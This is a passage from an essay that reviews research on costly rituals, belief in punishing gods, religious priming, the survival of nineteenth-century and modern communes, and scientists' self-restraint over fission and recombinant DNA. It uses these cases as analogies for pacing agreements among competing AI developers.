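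Kavadi performers gave 0.73 standard deviations more to a Hindu temple than people who had only prayed and sung. If donations followed a bell curve, an average performer would have given more than about three quarters of the people in the milder ritual. People who had only watched the kavadi gave at least as much as the performers, which supports Joseph Henrich's idea that a sacrifice can influence onlookers. However, the study had only 86 participants, who chose which rituals to attend, and the money stayed within their own religion. The researchers also asked for donations straight after an overwhelming experience, whereas an AI developer would have to keep holding back for months after the mood had passed.

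### Does sacrifice create commitment or reveal it?

Rivals could become more trustworthy by adopting painful or expensive rituals if such rituals make people more committed. If the rituals only reveal who was already committed, they can at most help committed people find each other.

Martin Lang and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by replacing ritual with a fee. As Northover and colleagues recount, Czech students could join a group whose members gave up part of their money before each round of a cooperation game, or a group that charged nothing. The fee benefited nobody. When it was 15% of a player's money, 57% of those who had cooperated in an earlier game chose the group that charged it, compared with 32% of those who had not. The fee therefore raised the share of cooperators in that group, but it deterred many cooperators and still let in about a third of the free riders,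 which would be far too many in a race between four or five companies.

Lang (2023) reports four further experiments with 1,440 Americans, in which groups competed for resources. People who chose to make a costly gesture were more cooperative, and groups of such people would have won most contests with other groups. These benefits did not appear when the researchers assigned people to make the gesture. A sacrifice that a company is forced to make, for example by a regulator, may therefore reveal little about its convictions. A company whose staff willingly make sacrifices may simply become better at beating its rivals.

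The theory also assumes that believers find rituals less costly than outsiders do. Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues (2025), in *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius*, asked 369 people to estimate the costs and benefits of taking part in the kavadi ritual. Tamils, whose tradition it is, estimated lower physical costs and higher benefits than Christians did, as the theory predicts. But they also estimated higher material costs, perhaps because they know what the preparations involve.

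### Gods who punish, tested with dice

A belief that a god sees everything should matter most when no human can detect cheating. *Gods are watching and so what?* (Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues, 2023) describes a game that creates this situation with a die, two cups and 30 coins. Suppose one cup is for the player and the other is for a stranger. For each coin, the player silently picks a cup and then rolls a die that comes up either black or white. The coin should go into the chosen cup if the die shows black and into the other cup if it shows white.

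Because the player chooses a cup only in their head, nobody can tell whether a particular coin is in the wrong one. But an honest player should put about 15 of the 30 coins in each cup, and will give the stranger 10 or fewer only about one time in 20. If far more than one in 20 players do this, some of them are cheating. In the race game's terms, the chance of detection, *d*, is zero for any single betrayal, so only conscience or fear of a god deters the player.

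Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues used this game in *Moralistic Gods, Supernatural Punishment and the Expansion of Human Sociality* (2016), with 591 people in eight communities, from Siberian herders to Tanzanian foragers. The stranger was an anonymous person who shared the player's religion but lived far away, such as a Hindu from a distant village for players in Mauritius. In one version players could cheat to benefit themselves, and in another to benefit fellow believers in their own community. Players who thought their god punished wrongdoing and knew people's thoughts and actions gave more coins to the distant believer.

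Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019), in *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, extended the research to 2,228 people in 15 populations. They added a simpler game in which players could divide 10 coins however they liked. Belief in a watching, punishing god was again associated with greater generosity to distant believers. Bendixen and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, call the association "small but robust." The games' total stakes were about a day's wages.

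Bendixen and colleagues then examined whether it matters what a god punishes. They had asked people to list what angered their god and counted how many of the answers were moral offences, such as hurting others. Across all the sites, they found no reliable link between naming moral offences and cooperation. In a few places, people who named only moral offences were about 5 percentage points more likely to give the distant believer a coin than people who named none, a difference of 1.5 coins out of 30, but the estimates were also consistent with little or no effect. Beliefs about a god's knowledge and readiness to punish predicted cooperation better than beliefs about its moral concern did. On this evidence, belief may help mainly by making people think they are watched and could be punished, which is closer to the case for outside checks than to the idea that shared values bind people.

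Religious practice also had uneven effects. When Xygalatas and colleagues used the dice game in Mauritius in 2018, people who had more often performed the kavadi cheated slightly less, but frequent prayer and pilgrimage made no difference. On the island of Tanna in Vanuatu, Quentin Atkinson found that people who prayed more were fairer to distant believers, while churchgoing had no effect. LEVYNA, a Czech laboratory that took part in another study in Mauritius, reported that people who believed in sorcery were more likely to break the rules.

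All these studies compare people who already hold different beliefs, so some other difference between them could explain the results. To show that religion itself changes behaviour, an experimenter has to make religion more prominent for some randomly chosen people than for others.

### Reminders of God

Psychologists study this question with priming, which means exposing people to an idea and observing whether it affects what they do next. In *God Is Watching You* (2007), Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan asked 50 people to rearrange jumbled words into sentences. For half of them, the words included "divine," "God" and "prophet." Everyone then received ten dollars and could leave any of it for an anonymous stranger. Those who had seen the religious words left $4.22 on average, compared with $1.84 for the others.

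A second experiment with 75 people produced a similar result. People left $4.56 on average after religious words and $2.56 after neutral ones. Shariff and Norenzayan also gave some people words such as "jury," "police" and "contract," and this group left $4.44, almost as much as those given religious words. If these results were sound, thinking about courts would encourage generosity about as well as thinking about God.

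However, both experiments were small. In 2015, Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough published *The Effects of Implicit Religious Primes on Dictator Game Allocations*, a much larger repeat of the study. They had registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data. The religious words did not make people give more.

In *Religious Priming* (2016), Shariff and three colleagues responded to the growing disagreement by combining the results of 93 studies. In the 25 that measured how people treated others, reminders of religion raised helpful behaviour by about 0.27 standard deviations. The reminders had no reliable effect on people who were not religious, which makes sense if they work by bringing existing beliefs to mind.

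A combined estimate can mislead if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Small studies, in particular, tend to get published only when they find large effects. Michiel van Elk and colleagues examined this problem in *Meta-Analyses Are No Substitute for Registered Replications* (2015), using the data that Shariff's team had collected. One correction measures how the reported effect shrinks as studies get more precise, then estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. The effect of priming disappeared under this correction but remained under a different one. Van Elk and colleagues concluded that only large, preregistered studies could settle the question.

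Subtle religious reminders have had little effect in later studies. In *Implicit and Explicit Influences of Religious Cognition on Dictator Game Transfers* (2018), Joseph Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough found in two online experiments that hidden religious words had no effect on generosity, even among believers. When they pooled their results with those of similar earlier studies, the average effect was small and could have been zero. But openly asking people to think about religion made believers slightly more generous. In *Supernatural Norm Enforcement* (2019), Cindel White and colleagues likewise found that believers kept less for themselves after thinking about God or karma.

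Open reminders also have a weakness, because people may guess what the researcher hopes to see. In *Religiosity and resource allocation in Marajó, Brazil*, Cohen and Baimel avoided some of the artificiality of the laboratory by running the dice game with Christians on a Brazilian island. Players gave more coins to distant believers when a Bible and a crucifix were present. Together, the later studies suggest that a reminder can have a small effect if people notice it and already believe. A safety slogan in the background at an AI company would probably do little, especially for staff who never shared the conviction.

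### What people say and what they do

In *Does Religious Belief Promote Prosociality?* (2012), the psychologist Luke Galen argued that many of the field's studies relied on religious people's descriptions of themselves, or on the opinions of others who assumed that religious people were good. When believers did behave more generously, it was often towards people of their own faith. He also objected that researchers tended to compare devout people with half-hearted believers and overlook committed atheists, so a benefit of belonging to any close community could look like a benefit of belief.

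Later evidence supports much of his criticism. In *Religiosity Predicts Prosociality, Especially When Measured by Self-Report* (2024), John Michael Kelly, Stephanie Kramer and Shariff combined 237 samples with more than 800,000 participants. The correlation between religiosity and good behaviour was 0.15 when people reported on themselves and 0.06 when researchers measured what they did. The smaller correlation accounts for less than half a percent of the differences in people's behaviour. Brief experiments may miss help that religious people give over many years, such as volunteering, but people may also exaggerate their good behaviour when they report it themselves.

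Northover and colleagues found a similar gap between reputation and conduct. Members of a religion trust people who follow its rules, and there is good evidence that they also treat those people better. It is still unclear whether people who follow the rules deserve the extra trust. *Intuitive moral bias favors the religiously faithful* found that people intuitively associate faith with helping others. This gives people a reason to fake a belief that earns more trust than it warrants.

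People also respond to what a partner does. In one experiment that Northover and colleagues describe, Christians played 100 rounds of a game in which they judged whether a supposed partner was telling the truth about a coin toss. The partner was a computer that told the truth 66% of the time. Participants came to trust it about 66% of the time, whether its profile described an active volunteer for religious causes or someone who never volunteered. Rivals who can see each other's records may similarly stop paying attention to each other's professed beliefs.

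Circumstances can also override conviction. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students across a campus to give a talk, past a man slumped in a doorway and coughing. Some were preparing to speak about the Good Samaritan, who stopped to help an injured stranger. The topic had no clear effect on whether they offered help, but time pressure did. Among students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. The study was small, but it is relevant to competing AI developers, who are also under time pressure.

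### How far religious cooperation reaches

Very few experiments have compared how religious people treat their own group with how they treat others. Northover and colleagues found two: Orbell's and a study by John Shaver and colleagues in Mauritius. In the Mauritius study, Christians and Hindus could show trust by sending money to people they saw in photographs, some of whom wore a cross or Hindu prayer ash. More frequent worshippers sent more to people who shared their ancestry and wore their religion's symbol, and less to people of the other ancestry who wore the other religion's symbol.

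A comparison of 60 societies by Sosis and colleagues is also discouraging. Men went through harsher rituals in societies that were often at war, but the harshness of the rituals was unrelated to how much men shared food or worked together. Harsh shared sacrifices may be especially useful for preparing people to fight another group.

Other research suggests that religion can make people more generous to outsiders. Michael Pasek and colleagues ran the largest test in *Thinking About God Encourages Prosociality Toward Religious Outgroups* (2023), with more than 4,700 Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Jews in the Middle East, Fiji and the United States. When participants thought about God before dividing money with a stranger, they gave 11% more, an increase equal to about 4% of the total available. The increase was as large for strangers from another religion as for those from their own. In the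 research across 15 societies, belief in watchful gods was also sometimes associated with generosity to people of other religions. LEVYNA reports that this association varied from place to place and seemed to depend on the groups not being hostile to each other.

A pilgrimage may also broaden people's loyalties. Pakistan used a lottery to choose who could go to Mecca in 2006, so David Clingingsmith and colleagues could compare winners and losers who had been equally keen to go. Among the 1,605 applicants they surveyed, those who had made the pilgrimage were more likely to say that non-Muslims were equal to Muslims, and more willing to pray in mosques of other schools of Islam. The lottery makes this strong evidence that the journey changed what people said, but the researchers did not test whether the pilgrims would give up anything for a non-Muslim.

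None of these outsiders was competing with the giver for a prize. A stranger in another town who receives a few extra coins cannot use them against the giver, whereas an AI developer that slows down may lose the market to a rival. The best-supported finding is that people who regularly practise a religion together are somewhat more cooperative with one another, though this may be partly because cooperative people are more willing to take part. No experiment has shown that they will make a sacrifice for a rival. To use this effect, AI developers would probably need staff from competing companies to take part in the same demanding practices together, since a separate culture of sacrifice inside each company could strengthen loyalty to that company alone.

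## Why communes with many rituals outlasted secular ones

The experiments on religion and cooperation involved small sums, and most ended within hours. Communes are a longer and harsher test, because their members depended on each other for years and could lose their homes if too many others stopped contributing.

Members of a commune share property and work, and often split what they produce equally. In a commune of 100 people, a member who skips a day in the fields loses only a hundredth of the food that day's work would have produced, and the other 99 lose the rest. If many members do this, the hardest workers tire of supporting them and leave, which makes life worse for those who remain. A commune that lasts for decades has probably found a way to limit this free riding. Americans started hundreds of communes in the nineteenth century, some to serve God and others to prove that socialism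 worked, so researchers can compare how long each kind survived.

### The survival gap

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter hoped that these old communes held lessons for the young people founding new ones in the 1960s. In *Commitment and Community* (1972), she compared 30 of them and counted nine as successful because they had lasted at least 25 years, about a generation. She thought every commune had to solve three problems, and she described two "commitment mechanisms" for solving each problem.

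| Problem | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping members | Sacrifice and investment | Giving up alcohol; handing over property that leavers do not get back |
| Binding members together | Renunciation and communion | Limiting contact with outsiders; eating, working and worshipping together |
| Getting members to follow the rules | Mortification and transcendence | Confessing faults to others; believing that the group's way of life has a higher authority |

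The successful communes used more of these mechanisms. Kanter played down the importance of religion, but Bader, Mencken and Parker point out in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (2006) that every commune in her sample that reached 25 years was religious. With no secular successes, it is hard to separate the effect of her mechanisms from the effect of faith. Her cut-off also groups a commune that lasted 24 years with one that collapsed within months.

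Later studies used larger samples. *Religion and the Survival of Utopian Communities* (1973), by Karen Stephan and Edward Stephan, covered 143 communes that operated between 1776 and 1900. Of the religious communes, 63% lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. *Religion and Intragroup Cooperation* (2000), by Richard Sosis, covered 200 communes. Twenty years after their founding, 39% of the religious communes and 6% of the secular ones still existed.

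These results are closer than they look. If a commune's risk of folding had stayed constant from year to year, it would have been about 4.5% a year for religious communes in both studies. For secular communes, it would have been 16% in the Stephans' sample and 13% in Sosis's.

Two groups in the same Indiana village illustrate the gap. The Harmony Society, a sect of German Protestants led by George Rapp, began building the village in 1814. Its members had pooled their property and taken up celibacy, and they prospered. In 1825 they sold the village to Robert Owen, a Welsh manufacturer who believed that the right surroundings would make people cooperative. Owen called it New Harmony and let in almost anyone. Hundreds came, but too few of them knew how to farm or run the workshops, and they quarrelled about who was doing the work. They rewrote their constitution several times before the community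 broke up in 1827. The Harmonists moved to Pennsylvania, built another village and kept going until 1905.

Owen's followers had taken over houses, workshops and cleared fields, so poverty does not easily explain their failure. But the Harmonists differed from them in more than religion. They had emigrated together, spoke German in an English-speaking country and had about twenty years' experience of living communally.

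### Counting the sacrifices

Religious communes may have outlasted secular ones because of what their members believed or because of what they had to do. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tried to separate these explanations with data on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They counted the sacrifices, taboos and rituals each commune required of its members, such as giving up alcohol, wearing identical clothing, handing over possessions or limiting contact with outsiders. They then compared each commune's total with how long it lasted.

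Religious communes imposed more than twice as many requirements as secular ones. Among the religious communes, those with more requirements tended to last longer, even after Sosis and Bressler controlled for population, income and founding date. Once they controlled for the number of requirements, being religious no longer predicted that a commune would last longer.

Secular communes that demanded more of their members lasted no longer than those that demanded less. This was surprising, because a ban on alcohol should put off lazy people whether the commune is socialist or Christian.

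It may seem odd that religion made no difference by itself and yet sacrifices helped only religious communes. These invented lifespans show how both can be true:

| | Few requirements | Many requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Religious commune | 8 years | 40 years |
| Secular commune | 8 years | 8 years |

In this example, neither a faith with few demands nor sacrifice without faith helps a commune survive. If the real pattern is similar, AI developers could copy a strict sect's sacrifices without gaining any of the benefit, because their shared convictions about safety are mostly secular.

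### Did old communes simply collect more rules?

Causation could also run the other way, with longer survival leading to more rules. Suppose every religious commune adds one rule every five years, and the rules have no effect at all. A commune that lasts 50 years will end up with ten rules, and one that lasts five years will have one. The number of rules will then correlate perfectly with how long communes survived. Long-lived communes also leave behind more diaries, contracts and visitors' accounts, so historians are more likely to know what they demanded of their members.

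*Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) describes several of Jonathan Andelson's objections to Kanter's study. One was that Kanter recorded a commune as celibate if it had practised celibacy at any time. Another was that the number of mechanisms reveals little about how strong each one was. Any simple count of requirements has the same problem, because giving up coffee adds as much as giving up sex. Andelson also objected that Kanter never tested her mechanisms directly against how long communes lasted, a comparison that Sosis and Bressler did make.

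The number of requirements did not correlate with lifespan among the secular communes, which is a reason to think that the requirements helped the religious ones last. If the correlation arose only because longer-lived communes had more time to make rules and leave records, it should have appeared among the secular communes too. However, most secular communes folded so early that they had little time to accumulate rules, and a correlation is harder to detect when nearly all the lifespans are short. A stronger test would count only the rules that a commune adopted in its first year or two, and then see how long it survived.

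Age matters for other reasons. In *Paradise Lost?* (2009), the sociologist James Kitts analysed when American communes folded between 1609 and 1965. He found strong evidence that they became sturdier as they matured, but also that they weakened in some ways as they grew old. Separately, a commune's basic design became safer to use as it gained acceptance. Religious founders could borrow from monasteries and older sects, whereas Owen was trying something that few people had seen work. Some of the religious advantage may therefore have come from using a familiar model.

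### Who joined and who stayed

The Shakers seem at first to be an ideal example of demanding requirements helping a commune last. They came to America from England in the late eighteenth century under Ann Lee. They lived without sex, private property or wages, and confessed their sins to elders. By 1850 they had 3,842 members in 21 communities, according to *An Economic Approach to Religious Communes* (Coşgel, 2022), which reviews the economist John Murray's research on Shaker records.

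Celibacy seems not to have kept out people who only wanted shelter. The Shakers rarely turned people away, and membership of the community that Murray studied near Albany rose when the American economy did badly. Men who joined during a downturn were less likely to stay. Murray also used signatures on Shaker documents to estimate how many members could write. The early Shakers were literate and skilled, but later recruits were less literate than both established members and people living nearby. Economists would expect this if everyone receives the same reward, because the arrangement most attracts people who could earn least elsewhere.

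The Shakers' demands drove some people out only after they had joined and found they could not bear the life. A farming village can feed a few temporary members without much harm, but a developer that joins a pacing agreement in bad faith may need only a short head start to benefit from breaking it.

Murray also found that adults who had chosen to join stayed longer than people who had entered as children. In the kibbutz games, members who had joined as adults likewise took less from the common pot than those born there, so communes seem better at attracting committed people than at raising them.

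### Language, leaders and families

Many of the longest-lasting communes were founded by migrants who had formed a sect in Europe and crossed the Atlantic together. When John Hall reanalysed Kanter's data in 1988, he found that a common ethnic background was strongly related to commitment. A shared belief in otherworldly powers was a second route to commitment. People who shared a language and customs would have found it easier to understand each other, and harder to settle among strangers if they left.

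The Icarians, French followers of the socialist Étienne Cabet, lasted far longer than most secular communes. They started arriving in the United States in 1848, and their last community closed in 1898, although they quarrelled and split several times. Like the Harmonists, they were foreigners who shared a language. One case proves little, but it suggests that ethnic ties may explain some of the longevity that researchers attribute to faith.

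Leadership is harder to assess. When members dispute who should be in charge, a religious commune can appeal to doctrine, while a secular one has to persuade them each time. But an inspiring founder does not seem to be enough to keep a commune going. The website Peaceful Societies (2005) summarises work by the anthropologist Christoph Brumann, who found that charismatic leaders had founded two thirds of the communes in his sample. Only a quarter of those communes survived for more than 15 years.

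The Hutterites avoid depending on charismatic leaders. When a colony needs a new preacher, members put the candidates' names in a hat and draw one, trusting God to guide the choice. Hanna Kienzler, in a study described by Peaceful Societies, points out that their sixteenth-century founder, Jakob Hutter, was highly charismatic. The movement may have needed such a person to begin, but it has lasted more than four centuries without him.

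Brumann also thought that successful communes stayed between 75 and 500 members and could divide when they grew too large. A Hutterite colony prepares to split when it reaches about 130 to 150 people. It buys land, and half its members move there. By contrast, the splits among AI companies mostly followed arguments and produced new competitors. A planned split lets people who want to run things their own way leave without becoming enemies.

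Kanter thought that couples might put each other before the group, so communes could benefit from either celibacy or group marriage, but Brumann found that monogamous communes tended to last longer. The Hutterites, who marry and have many children, fit his account. The Shakers survived for generations without marriage. Celibacy may have helped them cooperate, but it may also have made it almost impossible for them to last, because they could replace members only by finding converts or taking in children from outside. Their numbers fell after 1850 as members left or died, and only one active community remains, in Maine.

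### Modern communes and the importance of land

Most early studies compared religious and secular communes without controlling for several other differences at once. Bader and colleagues controlled for such differences in a study of modern American communes. They checked which groups listed in a 1995 directory still existed in 2000. Of the 454 they could trace, 85 had disbanded. The survival rate was 86% for religious communes and 78% for secular ones, which corresponds to yearly risks of disbanding of about 3% and 5%. This gap is much narrower than in the nineteenth century, although these communes had already survived long enough to appear in the directory.

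Bader and colleagues then controlled for each commune's age, size, location, leadership, shared meals, joining fee, income sharing and ownership of land, and the difference between religious and secular communes was no longer statistically significant. Larger communes and older ones were more likely to survive. Communes that owned their land had about two and a half times the odds of survival, perhaps because a landlord could not sell it or raise the rent. One Californian commune in the sample folded after four years, when the land it occupied was sold.

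Bader and colleagues concluded that religion has no simple, direct effect on survival, but their figures don't rule one out. Before the adjustments, the odds of survival were about 1.8 times as high for religious communes as for secular ones. Afterwards they were still about 1.5 times as high, but missing information had cut the sample to 233, which made an effect of that size hard to distinguish from chance. Adjusting for age may also have hidden part of the effect, because the religious communes were about three and a half years older on average, and religion could be the reason they had lasted that long.

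Land ownership also doesn't explain why religious communes survived more often than secular ones. Religious communes were at a disadvantage here, since only 37% of them owned all their land, compared with 58% of secular communes.

Joining fees and compulsory income sharing made no clear difference to communes' survival, which counts against the idea that all sacrifices strengthen a group. But the directory did not record taboos or rituals, so Bader and colleagues could not repeat Sosis and Bressler's test. It also left out monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the strictest communities in the country.

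### How the kibbutzim kept their best workers

Common property can also hold a commune together by making it expensive to leave. Nineteenth-century communes often kept whatever departing members had brought with them. When the heirs of a dead member of the Zoar commune in Ohio demanded a share of its property, the US Supreme Court ruled against them in 1852.

Abramitzky argues in *The Limits of Equality* (2007) that this kind of lock-in was central to the kibbutzim. Most kibbutzim are secular and socialist, so their survival is evidence against the view that only religious communes last. The first dates from 1910, and in 1995 there were 268 with about 120,000 members.

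Abramitzky sees their equal sharing of income partly as insurance. The founders were young immigrants with similar prospects, and none knew who would fall ill or turn out to have a valuable talent, so it made sense to agree in advance that everyone would receive the same. The difficulty came later, when some members knew they were talented and could earn more in a city.

Suppose half the members of a kibbutz each produce 10 a year and the other half each produce 4, and that they could earn the same amounts elsewhere. Equal sharing gives each of them 7, so the more productive half would gain 3 by leaving. Now suppose the kibbutz also owns houses and factories worth 3 a year to each member, and that members who leave lose their share. Staying is then worth 10 to everyone, so the more productive members have no financial reason to leave.

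If the common assets lose value and yield only 1 a year, staying is worth 8, and the productive members will leave unless the kibbutz gives them more. It could let them keep 9 of what they produce and leave 5 for the others. With the 1 from common assets, the productive members would get 10 and the rest 6, so the kibbutz would survive but would no longer share equally.

Conviction can make up some of the difference. A productive member who would feel a loss of 2 at abandoning the kibbutz and its ideals would stay for 8. This loss is the internal cost *k* from the race game, and it has to be higher when the kibbutz can take less from someone who leaves.

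A financial crisis in the late 1980s allowed Abramitzky to compare the two forces. A government anti-inflation programme unexpectedly left some kibbutzim much poorer than others. New regulation stopped them borrowing from one another, so each had to rely on its own wealth. Richer kibbutzim kept more of their equality. Abramitzky also found that fewer people left the wealthy kibbutzim during the period when all kibbutzim still shared equally, and that leavers were better educated and more skilled than those who stayed. More than a fifth of members left between 1983 and 1995. By 2004, only about 15% of kibbutzim still practised full equal sharing.

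Ideology also helped kibbutzim keep equal sharing, and those in the more socialist of the two main federations were almost 20 percentage points more likely to do so. But Abramitzky found that wealth explained more of the variation in equality than ideology did, and that ideology was not an important influence on how many people left. The difference between wealth and ideology may be exaggerated because belief is harder to measure. A federation's politics are only a rough guide to what the members of a particular kibbutz believed, especially as each generation was less ideological than the one before.

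In a pacing agreement, the developer best placed to win the race is in the position of the talented commune member. It gives up the most by keeping pace with the others, so it has the strongest reason to leave, and its departure would do the most harm. The kibbutz remedy would be to give developers a valuable shared asset that they would lose if they raced. Jointly owned computing power might work, if competition law allowed it. A leading company might still leave if it thought winning was worth more than its share of the asset.

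### Sacrifices for claims that nobody can disprove

None of this explains why communes that demanded more sacrifices lasted longer only if they were religious. Sosis and Bressler drew on the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, who argued in *Ritual and Religion in the Making of Humanity* (1999) that religions rest on claims nobody can test, such as that God is one. People publicly accept such a claim when they take part in a ritual, and the rules their religion connects with the claim seem to be part of the order of the world. Members are then less likely to ask whether a particular rule is worth the trouble.

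Secular communes usually defended their rules by pointing to the results they expected. Owen's followers were supposed to share property because it would make them happier and more prosperous. They could see whether it had, and when it had not, they had little reason to continue. Religious communes, by contrast, "postpone potential failure until the next life," as the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge wrote in a passage quoted by Bader and colleagues.

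Events can disprove some religious claims. The American preacher William Miller calculated that Christ would return in 1844. When nothing happened, many of his followers lost faith in the prediction, and some joined the Shakers. The Shakers believed that the second coming had already taken place in spiritual form, a claim that the passing of a date could not disprove.

Rappaport's idea fits Sosis and Bressler's results, but Sosis and Bressler used it to explain a difference they had already found, so the same data cannot confirm it. They counted requirements but did not measure how sacred members considered them. Religious communes also met more often for worship and had doctrines that settled who was in charge, and either of these could have made their sacrifices more effective. Researchers could test the idea by finding secular communes whose members treated their principles as beyond question.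 If Rappaport was right, sacrifices should have helped those communes too.

The case for restraint in AI has a weakness much like Owen's, because it often rests on predictions. If a company holds back because it expects the next generation of models to be dangerous, and a rival releases such a model without a disaster, the company's staff may conclude that they gave up their lead for nothing. They might be wrong, since risky releases can go well several times before one causes a disaster. A moral principle would be less vulnerable, because no successful release could disprove the belief that it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk without their consent. People can hold that belief without religion, though it too could make them closed-minded.

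### What a long life reveals about cooperation

Survival is only an indirect measure of how well people cooperate. Members may stay because they have nowhere else to go, as some Hutterites perhaps do. A commune may also survive by hiring outsiders to do its work. The Shakers hired more outsiders over time, and Coşgel reports Murray's finding that communities which employed more of them were less likely to dissolve. A group can also cooperate well and still fail. Brook Farm, a commune in Massachusetts, never recovered after a fire in 1846 destroyed a large, nearly finished building.

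Rubin and colleagues think researchers should instead ask whether a commune is achieving what it set out to do. They surveyed present-day communities and received 215 usable responses, mostly from one representative of each. How a community made decisions mattered more to its success than anything else they examined, including its age. But they measured success by asking people to rate 13 statements about their community's decision-making, such as whether it was fair and easy to understand, so this result is hardly surprising. People who had left in frustration were also unlikely to have responded.

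Output is better evidence. According to Coşgel, Shaker farms and workshops were generally as productive as their neighbours', although Shakers earned nothing extra for working harder. Something was preventing the free riding that equal pay encourages. Since Shakers lived, worked and prayed in groups of 50 to 100, it may have been their faith, being watched by everyone around them, or both.

All these records concern cooperation within a commune, where members could see each other daily. The closest parallel to AI companies is how the kibbutzim dealt with one another before the crisis. Each ran its own farms and factories, but they all professed mutual aid, and they lent to each other until the government stopped them. Their shared ideology seems to have helped them carry each other's risks for decades. But they were not competing for a single prize, and a kibbutz that helped a struggling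 neighbour did not have to fear that the neighbour would use the money to put it out of business.

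## When scientific professions restrained themselves, and when they did not

Unlike kibbutzim, scientists compete for a single prize, because most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. They work for rival universities, companies and countries, but they have similar training, read the same journals and often feel an obligation to science as a whole. A profession is therefore the closest secular counterpart to a faith shared by competitors, as Islam was among Ensminger's traders.

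Scientists have tried to hold back dangerous work on nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, human embryo editing and mirror-image bacteria. The attempts differed in how much scientists had to give up, how hard they were competing, whether anyone would notice a breach, and what would happen to someone who committed one.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, years before anyone knew how to start one. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that in 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He also patented his ideas to control their use. British physicists found secrecy alien to science and suspected he wanted the patent for the money.

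Szilard learned in New York in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a bomb might be possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same question. In reminiscences published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if a chain reaction looked possible. But the letter said that a cable would follow if he and his colleagues agreed on any steps. No cable came for weeks, and the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

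Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered Szilard's first suggestion of secrecy with "Nuts!" But he agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia group's papers. On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them, and cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a competing group in Washington promised to withhold its future results.

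Joliot-Curie refused to withhold publication. He and his colleagues feared Hitler too, but they thought a bomb was many years away. Joliot-Curie also believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists, a conviction he shared with other physicists, and this gave him a reason to publish. The French could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French might struggle to raise money for nuclear energy. They had also seen a press report that wrongly suggested the Americans had already announced their main result.

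In the race game's terms, the French had a low *q*. A single paper could reveal the secret, and even if ten laboratories had each been 90% likely to stay silent, the chance of all ten doing so would have been only about 35%. In April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Scientists in Britain and Germany then warned their governments, and official nuclear research began in both countries.

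Szilard wanted Columbia to withhold its results even after the first French paper. He argued that Joliot-Curie would eventually have to do the same, because the Americans could read French results while the French could not read American ones. This argument would not work for pacing AI development, because a physicist who stops publishing can continue the research, perhaps at an advantage, whereas a developer that slows down falls behind.

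The physicists showed more restraint in 1940, after war had broken out. George Pegram of Columbia persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German physicists later concluded, wrongly, that it would not, and relied on deuterium, which they never had enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. But in June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had described, because they had not noticed its connection with fission.

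That month Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before publishing them. His committee would show sensitive papers only to a few researchers and eventually publish them with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Weart reports that within weeks physicists had imposed complete censorship on American fission research without help from the government.

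France's defeat had changed many minds. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The plan was also easier to maintain than Szilard's, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, so Breit did not have to trust every laboratory. The physicists gave up prompt publication but could still expect credit. They were keeping secrets from a common enemy while continuing the research that led to the bomb. AI companies could likewise hide their methods from foreign competitors, but that would not slow AI development at home.

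### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Recombinant DNA techniques combine genetic material from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early experiment made scientists more afraid that dangerous genes could escape from a laboratory, and also encouraged entrepreneurs. Paul Berg of Stanford had already postponed his own experiment, which would have put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut.

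In July 1974, Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every scientist observed the moratorium. It lasted only seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments.

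The Asilomar meeting was less high-minded than its reputation suggests. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos says the participants started setting guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability. Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) also stood to profit from a patent on the technique, which went on to earn about $255 million. According to *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025), someone who knew about the patent kept quiet because the news would probably have wrecked the meeting. AI developers already know how much money their rivals could make, so an agreement among them could not depend on that kind of secrecy.

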